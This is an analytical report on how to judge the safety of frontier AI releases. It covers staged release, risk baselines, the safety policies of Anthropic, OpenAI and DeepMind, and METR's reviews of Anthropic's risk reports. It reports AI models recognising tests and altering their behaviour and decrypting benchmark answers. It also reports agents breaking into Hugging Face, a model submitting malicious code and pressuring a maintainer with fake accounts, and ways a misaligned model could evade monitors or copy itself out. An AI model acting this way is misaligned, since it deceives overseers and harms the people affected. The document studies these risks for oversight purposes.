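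Developers can examine a model's internals for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an auditor knows the test results may be biased but can't correct for the bias.

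Benchmarks also become less reliable over time. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, but some of its answers have leaked into papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, which makes it harder for a developer to prove that its model lacks a dangerous skill. Leaks are more dangerous in tests of good behavior, because the model may have learned to give the expected answer without learning to behave that way outside the test.

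Other tests become too easy. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the best models rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Once every new model scores near the top, a test can't show how much more capable the newest one is.

### Releasing a model in stages

Tests can't fully reproduce real use, but a developer can collect some of the missing evidence by releasing a model in stages. The developer first gives a few people access and monitors what happens, then gives more people access only if the results meet conditions fixed in advance. Otherwise, the developer keeps access as it is, reduces it or withdraws the model.

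Anthropic staged its release of Claude Mythos 5 by type of customer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that selected partners got Mythos 5 first, while the public got Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it followed a government order rather than a preset safety condition.

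A developer can use the rule of three to work out how fast it can safely expand. For example, an AI agent might manage people's email and bank accounts, and a serious incident would be the agent losing a customer's savings. Each stage of the release would last three months and have ten times as many users as the one before.

| Stage | Users | Upper limit on the yearly rate per user, if there are no incidents | Incidents the next stage could still bring at that rate |
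|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of partner companies | 4,000 | 1 in 333 | 30 |
| Invited customers | 40,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30 |
| Customers in one country | 400,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30 |

The last column does not improve from one stage to the next. A stage with no incidents is still consistent with a rate that would produce about three incidents in another stage of the same size, or about 30 in a stage ten times larger. Growing tenfold at each stage is reasonable when the harm is lost savings, because a bank can refund 30 customers. If even one incident would be intolerable, each stage would have to be less than a third of the size of the last, so the release could never grow.

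These figures also assume that the developer notices every incident. An auditor can check this by planting fake incidents and counting how many the monitors catch. If they catch half, all the upper limits double. The first users also usually reveal little about misuse, because a developer chooses partners it trusts, so a year without incidents in hospitals is almost no evidence of what criminals would do with the same model.

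The conditions need to be set beforehand because a developer with customers waiting will be tempted to decide that an incident was minor. A regulator can also use the stages to divide the burden of proof. It might ask for modest evidence before a trial with 4,000 people, then refuse each expansion by default until the developer produces the results of the previous stage.

### The value of being able to change course

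The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why an irreversible decision should have to pass a stricter test. Their example was whether to develop a wild area that no one could later restore.

The same reasoning applies to a model that brings $10 billion a year if it is harmless and costs $30 billion a year if it is harmful. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and everyone will know which after a year. The expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or $2 billion a year. Over two years, the developer's options are worth:

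- **Publish the model for download now:** $4 billion, because nobody can withdraw it after the first year.
- **Wait a year, then release it only if it is harmless:** $8 billion.
- **Offer it on the company's own servers now, and withdraw it if it is harmful:** $10 billion.

The first option would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because $4 billion is more than zero. But publishing gives up the chance to act on what people learn during the year, a chance worth $6 billion here. Economists call this quasi-option value. It differs from the precautionary principle because it exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks.

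The argument depends on people learning more about the model's risks. If a harm is so rare that a year of use reveals nothing about it, the option to withdraw the model has no value. If people can learn about the model only by using it, waiting doesn't help, and a small trial is better than a full release or no release.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology speeds up growth in many industries but might cause a disaster, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society becomes more confident that there won't be a disaster as time passes without one, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Companies adopt it too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology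 that grows faster should be adopted more slowly. A single rule for all industries helps but generally isn't enough, because the potential damage differs between them.

How quickly society should become more confident in a technology depends on how often it would cause disasters if it were dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous. If a dangerous one would cause a disaster in 10% of years, ten years without a disaster reduce that chance to 26%. If it would do so in only 1% of years, they reduce it to 47%, which gives little reason to speed up.

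Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine who would choose to run a trial. In their model, a single developer chooses how novel to make its algorithm, and more novelty means more uncertainty about harm to everyone. The developer can release the algorithm to the whole population or test it on a small group first. It is exposed to any harm as one member of the population, but ignores the harm to everyone else.

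The developer therefore tests too rarely. With a million households in the model, it skips the trial until the expected harm per person is about a million times the level at which society would want one. Guerreiro and colleagues compare several remedies:

- **Approval after a trial** isn't enough on its own, because the developer still chooses an algorithm that is too novel.
- **Full liability** gives the best result without any other rule, because the developer pays for all the harm it causes.
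- **Liability capped at the developer's revenue** leads it to withdraw harmful algorithms after release, but it still takes too much risk beforehand.
- **Mandatory trials with capped liability** come close to the best result, as long as the trial is short compared with the algorithm's useful life.

The last result is attractive because a real company can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and because the developer wouldn't need a regulator's approval to release. It also addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own risks, since a developer can't avoid learning about a danger if the law requires it to look.

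But the model assumes that a tiny trial reveals the harm perfectly. That might be roughly true for an assistant that gives bad financial advice, but it can't be for a harm that affects one user in a million. It's also doubtful for a harm like political polarization, which may appear only when a large part of the population uses the same system. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that measuring such effects would be difficult and expensive.

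### Driverless cars in California

California has long used staged release for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, offer paid rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and Cruise halved its fleet at the request of California's DMV.

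Then, on October 2, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

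The regulators could act within weeks because the company still controlled the cars. But their information came largely from Cruise. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise denied this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. A preset condition for withdrawal is of little use if the regulator doesn't hear about the event that should trigger it.

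The mileage conditions can also be much too weak to prove safety. The DMV's 2025 draft rules would require 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rule out only a crash rate above about thirty times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures. A test of that length might identify a terrible car, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

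Waymo has since collected far more evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but the interval ran from 39% to 99% because there were so few such crashes.

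This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the streets where they drove, but it doesn't settle whether they kill fewer. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, that distance would result in about 1.4 deaths, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in four chance of covering it without a death. The comparison also gives little evidence of how safe the cars are in new conditions. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and a record from city streets can't show how the cars handle a breakdown at 65 miles per hour.

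Still, expansion could be justified before the cars had driven 275 million miles. In ordinary traffic there are about 170 reported crashes for every death, so a car that has far fewer crashes of every kind will probably kill fewer people too. An AI regulator would like to reason in the same way from small incidents to catastrophes, but nobody knows how many attempted biological attacks or disobedient agents there would be for every disaster. Near misses can show that a system is dangerous, but without a known ratio, their absence is much weaker evidence that it's safe.

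### Where staging fails

Staged release works by letting a few harms occur and then stopping the release. That is unacceptable if the first harm could be an epidemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Keeping the first stage small may not help much, since one user among 4,000 could start an epidemic. For such harms, the developer needs convincing evidence before the first stage, which includes any use by its own staff.

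Some harms also take longer to appear than a test or release stage lasts. Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it over the risk to patients' hearts, and a three-month trial of an AI companion would reveal little about its effects on a teenager over several years. A developer can lengthen the stages, but each extra year delays the benefits.

Staged release loses most of its value once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw the model. Offering the model on the developer's own servers for a year beforehand would reveal some faults, but only those that appear with its safeguards on, and anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove those safeguards. A better test would be to give trusted testers a version retrained to have no safeguards and see what they can do with it.

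The same problem arises if someone steals the weights during a limited release, because a release the developer planned as reversible could become permanent. Secure storage therefore has to be one of the conditions for starting the first stage.

When no feasible test can meet the required standard, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices: deploy the system with limited confidence that it is safe, don't deploy it, or set a less strict requirement for its early period of use. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and think engineers shouldn't disguise it by overstating the technical evidence.

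## Total risk or added risk: the baseline a developer is measured against

A developer that can't show its model is safe may still argue that releasing it would change little, because people can already get something just as dangerous elsewhere. Whether that argument works depends on the baseline, which is the situation an auditor compares the release to. For total risk, the baseline is a world with no models of that kind. For marginal risk, it is the world if this developer withheld its model and everyone else carried on.

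Suppose a model would raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from 0.1% to 1% if it were the only one of its kind. If the regulator allows an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points, the model fails. But if a rival already sells a model that is equally capable and equally easy to misuse, almost every attacker who would use the new model could use the rival's instead. Releasing the new model then raises the chance only from 1% to 1.02%, so it passes.

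But the rival can use the same argument. If a regulator told the rival to withdraw its model, it could reply that attackers would switch to the new one. Both companies would be right that withdrawing one model achieves almost nothing, yet withdrawing both would bring the chance back down to 0.1%.

A similar problem arose in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), where a fire from a locomotive merged with other fires and burned a man's property, which might have burned anyway. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial cause of the damage. Otherwise, two people who each started a fire could both escape liability by blaming each other.

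### Ten negligible risks

Risks from different models can also add up. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.5% and ten rival developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance triples to 1.5%. Yet each developer could defend its own increase as negligible, and each reviewer could agree. Later releases even look better than earlier ones in relative terms, because the first raises the risk by a fifth and the tenth by only 7%.

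None of the increases was negligible. If the disaster would kill a million people, each 0.1-point increase adds an expected loss of $10 billion a year, at $10 million a life. A cost-benefit analysis would require each release to bring more than that in benefits, so if all ten passed, their combined benefits would exceed their combined losses. A rule that ignores every increase below some cutoff could allow all ten even if they did more harm than good overall.

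A fixed baseline stops a model from looking safer just because other companies have released dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared a model's help with weapons to what people could do with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical threats. However, a fixed baseline doesn't limit the combined risk from several models, because ten models that each stay within a limit of 0.1 points can together add a full point.

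Misuse risks from different developers overlap a lot because an attacker needs only one model, while accident risks mostly add up. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the harm would have been no smaller if a rival had also had weak controls. "Someone else would do it anyway" is therefore a much better argument about help with weapons than about a company losing control of its own models.

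### Using the same baseline for benefits

If a developer subtracts the risks a rival would create anyway, it should also subtract the benefits the rival would provide. For example, suppose an assistant is worth $5 billion a year to its users and has an expected loss of $8 billion a year from misuse. If the developer held it back, a rival's product would produce nine-tenths of both the benefit and the loss.

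| | Subtract the total expected loss ($8 billion) | Subtract only the added loss ($0.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| **Count the total benefit ($5 billion)** | −$3 billion | +$4.2 billion |
| **Count only the added benefit ($0.5 billion)** | −$7.5 billion | −$0.3 billion |

The assistant fails whenever its benefits and risks are measured against the same baseline. It passes only if the developer counts all the benefits but only the added risk. A critic can make the opposite mistake and reject a good product by counting only its added benefit against its total risk.

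A release can fail on total risk and legitimately pass on added risk if a rival would otherwise supply a larger share of the danger than of the benefit. Suppose a release would bring $5 billion in benefits and $8 billion in losses, but a rival would supply 80% of the benefits and 95% of the losses anyway. The release then adds $1 billion in benefits and $0.4 billion in losses. A careful developer with a careless rival may be in this position, but to prove it, the developer needs evidence about a model it didn't build and safeguards it can't inspect.

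### How Anthropic's policy changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place, its 2025 policy called for interim measures that were just as protective. If those weren't possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and, in some cases, pause training.

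A footnote weakened this apparent promise by Anthropic to keep its own risk acceptable whatever other developers did. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace this clause to the original 2023 policy, which allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency".

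Version 3.0 replaced that policy on February 24, 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A pause could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

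Part of the argument is that attackers would otherwise use another company's model, which is plausible for misuse. The rest depends on Anthropic's research and influence preventing more harm than its models add. That may be true, but Anthropic has a financial reason to believe it.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a future model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, for example, Anthropic plans to protect it at least as strongly as its current models, cover more kinds of misuse, and advise policymakers on early detection. For the industry, it recommends a much more demanding standard, under which each developer should make a "strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such a weapon. Meeting this standard would probably require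 security against very well-resourced thieves, and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting it unless others do.

The company still has to report the total risk that remains after its safeguards. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
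- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. This check is useful, but the policy doesn't define "a major role".

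Anthropic also promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

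The conditions in the new commitments leave Anthropic free to proceed when it is unsure what rivals are doing, whereas the 2025 policy required stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model was dangerous. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

### GovAI's assessment

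Williams and Freund initially viewed the new policy rather negatively because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have damaged the company's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable but justifying deployment anyway won't have the same effect.

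They also feared that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's earlier policy, would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They criticized Anthropic for not following its own logic, since if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability level.

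Their view became more favorable when they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and then used the footnote, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more information, as it did. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

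The old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new risk reports should make it easier for the company to be candid, and they also cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better ones when the cost is comparable.

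I find the argument for honesty persuasive, but it supports publishing the reports more than dropping the limit. A developer can admit that its risk is too high and still deploy the model. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer, saying that some precautions do much less good if only one company takes them and that DeepMind's adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

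| Policy | What rivals have to do | What the developer may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Contribute to a high industry-wide risk | Justify going ahead by its marginal risk | Publish the extra analysis, and get board and trust approval if it plays a major role |
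| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards for that danger | Announce it, don't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Decline to follow its own | None specified |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, so its existing safeguards stay in place if there is doubt. But the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival may not mean much if that rival is careless. If the rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers, OpenAI's could drop from 99% to 51% and still meet it. The requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully would have to prevent such a drop, but if several companies each make a small adjustment, it raises the same problem as the ten negligible releases.

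When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't require a public announcement if this affects their judgment.

The adjustment clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify Astra.

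The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with European and Californian law, has no clause that allows for rivals, unlike the company's Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The company decides what counts as acceptable under both frameworks.

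### Open-weight models

The marginal-risk test became popular in the debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected that many studies had shown how people could misuse these models without showing how much risk the models added beyond that from search engines and other existing tools. They asked researchers to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defenses, then estimate how much risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against, and to state their assumptions.

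This was a fair demand, and later trials with an internet-only comparison group met part of it. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research at the time was insufficient to determine the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse. The marginal risk could still have been large, so whether open models stayed available would depend on who had the burden of proof.

By late 2026 the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones. Closed developers can now argue that if an open model with the same dangerous ability will arrive in six months, holding theirs back delays the danger by six months at most. But six months may be enough for defenders to fix a lot of software. Releasing the closed model may also help open developers catch up, for example by letting them train on its answers. In that case, their progress depends partly on the closed developer's own decision.

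Attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model, which weakens any argument by its developer that equally capable closed models are already on sale. In the earlier example of 100 attackers a year, a closed model whose safeguards stop 99% of them adds about 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, while the first open model with the same abilities adds almost 1 in 100.

Once an open model at a given level of capability has been released, a second one adds almost no risk. The marginal-risk test is therefore harder to pass for the first open model at each level than for later ones. Nobody can withdraw the first model after its release, so the baseline stays higher unless defenses improve.

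A baseline fixed in 2021 or 2023 has the opposite problem. It would eventually stop a company from releasing a model weaker than ones that millions of people had already downloaded. That would deprive users of a product without making anyone safer. One compromise is to include a rival's model in the baseline only if no one can withdraw it. Downloaded models would then count, but two companies with closed models couldn't each justify a release by pointing to the other's model.

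### Who gains from each baseline

Judging developers only on the risk they add favors companies that release second, and it gives every company a reason to describe its rivals as reckless and close behind. Users get more products sooner. The least careful developer also gains, because its conduct lowers the standard for everyone else, while people who don't use AI bear the accumulated risk.

If only one developer has to keep its total risk low, its rivals can take its customers, which is the situation Anthropic fears. Requiring the same of all developers mainly helps the people who would otherwise bear the risk without any benefit, though it also favors large companies over start-ups.

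### Would a regulator covering every developer solve the problem?

Several AI companies want governments to help. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by AI companies with government measures so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary action isn't enough, and that if the risk is large, the most realistic approach is regulation followed by international coordination.

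A regulator with power over every developer could limit the combined risk directly. If it accepted a total of 0.3 percentage points, it could allow three models that add 0.1 points each, or ten that add 0.03. It would still have to choose which models to allow. Approving them in order of application would reward developers for rushing, while favoring the most beneficial models would require evidence about benefits that safety cases usually leave out.

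But most regulators can't reach every developer. Suppose a national regulator covers seven of the ten developers in the earlier example and makes each cut its added risk from 0.1 points to 0.01. If the risks add up, the total falls from 1 point to 0.37. If they overlap because attackers need only one model, the attackers switch to a model from one of the other three developers, and the total hardly falls.

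One country can therefore do a lot by itself to prevent accidents at its own companies. To prevent misuse, it needs other countries to impose similar rules. It also needs defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

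## How outside reviewers have tested a developer's case

Where no regulator decides on a deployment, the main check on a developer's case is an outside reviewer working with the developer's consent. The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Its reviews of the August 2026 report are a good test of what outside review can achieve, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions but found much of the case for them weak.

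### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the dangers of misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. It assesses the models Anthropic had on July 15, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall.

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic lists eight ways that such a model, given powerful access inside an organization, could lead to catastrophe. It might, for example, deliberately do poor safety research, corrupt the training of later models, copy itself to computers outside the company's control, or interfere with decisions inside a government.

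Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do if unchecked, times the chance that nobody stops it.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Would it do catastrophic harm? | Would safeguards fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
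| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low, together with the next column (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Two further claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is good enough. Anthropic supports this mainly by describing how carefully it looked for other routes. Claim 8 is that people are unlikely to have made the models misaligned on purpose.

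Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. It is the most important claim because several of the others depend on it. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior and treats this as evidence that no such misalignment exists, which is reasonable only if a model could not have hidden it.

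The risk estimate depends heavily on Claim 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of unknown misalignment in most situations, a 20% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 0.06%. But if Claim 1 is false and the model is good at hiding, the clean record is weaker evidence and the safeguards work less well. With a 10% chance of misalignment and a 90% chance that the safeguards fail, the risk is 1.8%, thirty times as high. An auditor who was 90% sure of Claim 1 would put the overall risk at about 0.23%, and more than three-quarters of that would come from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

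Claim 5 relies partly on Anthropic's argument that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that the company would notice at least one and respond in time. Even if monitoring had only a 5% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50, as long as the chances were independent. They wouldn't be independent if the attempts were all of a kind that the monitoring misses. The argument also fails for a single act with irreversible results, a case Anthropic addresses separately.

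### Why "very low" became "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was still "very low" in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised it to "low" in the report it published on August 14.

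Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change looks more like a loss of confidence than the discovery of a new danger. There was good reason to be less confident, since the new models were more capable than those in the February report. Part of the case also rests on experiments with models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Their bad behavior was easy to spot, and Anthropic doubted that ordinary training would produce anything as extreme, but it became less sure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

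Anthropic judged the expected harm from known misalignment and published the report before reviewing the transcripts of one of the most serious known cases. The incident happened during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in October that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

The ratings are also hard to use because neither is a probability. One reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 couldn't tell from the ratings whether the models were within it or how much closer to it they had moved since February.

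Anthropic included Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors of reasoning, but its opinion is weak evidence about whether Claude models are hiding something.

### The benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier

The August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. Anthropic's policy requires an account of the expected benefits when the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. A claim about the benefits of a whole company is much harder to check than a claim about one product, because an auditor can ask how many patients a medical model has helped but can't observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

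Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument in October in a public reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei calls the argument the "race to the top" and says that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. He listed steps Anthropic had taken at a commercial cost, including its support for a California safety law, strict biological filters, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

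As counterevidence, Calvin had cited Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its decision to drop its commitment to pause if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied that some of these were ordinary business and Anthropic could have handled others better, but that the steps it had taken for safety "far outweigh" them.

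Whether the benefits exceed the risks is a matter of judgment, since neither list measures a reduction in risk. The cost of a precaution to Anthropic is evidence of the company's sincerity, but it doesn't measure how much harm the precaution prevents. A filter could lose the company $100 million in sales and prevent nothing, or cost very little and prevent an epidemic. To weigh the benefit against the risk, someone would have to estimate what other companies did differently because of Anthropic and how much danger that removed, then subtract any danger Anthropic created by making its rivals hurry. No one can calculate a break-even probability from a list of benefits and a misalignment risk rated "low".

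There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. In September 2026 it promised to give outside evaluators deep access, and OpenAI soon promised the same. But rivals can also follow Anthropic in the wrong direction, as Williams and Freund feared when it weakened its policy in February.

### METR's verdicts

On October 20, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

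METR mostly accepted what Clymer and colleagues call an argument from inability, and such arguments stop holding as models improve. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities involved in AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The agreement about July's models is therefore little evidence about their successors. METR's review appeared 97 days after the date the report covers, and Anthropic had by then released at least one successor, Claude Opus 5.

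On November 5, METR gave its second verdict, on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. In August, Anthropic had concluded that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research progress from its level before AI assistance.

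These two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is severe. But the warning is useful only if it comes in time, and METR was describing something that might have happened almost four months earlier.

The word "plausible" also makes the outcome depend on who has the burden of proof. If Anthropic has to show that its models are below the threshold, a plausible crossing counts as a crossing and the company has to respond, but it doesn't have to respond if a reviewer must show that the models are above the threshold.

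### Agreeing with a conclusion and finding it proved

METR had drawn this distinction most clearly in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report didn't give enough evidence to establish it.

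Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and pointed out that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey. Even if 15 people out of 15 say "no", the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of colleagues who would say "yes" is almost one in five. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of it.

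METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. In effect, METR supplied evidence that Anthropic had a duty to supply. Some of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision, because the public had to use the model for a while before the lack of such reports could be observed. The release turned out to be acceptable on this point, but Anthropic hadn't shown that beforehand.

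A reviewer who is 80% sure that the risk is low agrees with the developer, but should still reject the developer's case if the standard of proof is 99%. The headline "METR agrees that the risk is low" can therefore be accurate even when the developer has not met the standard.

### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic's reviewers usually see more than the public does. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) redacted passages that would help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive passages with too little public benefit to justify publishing them. It showed METR the full text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

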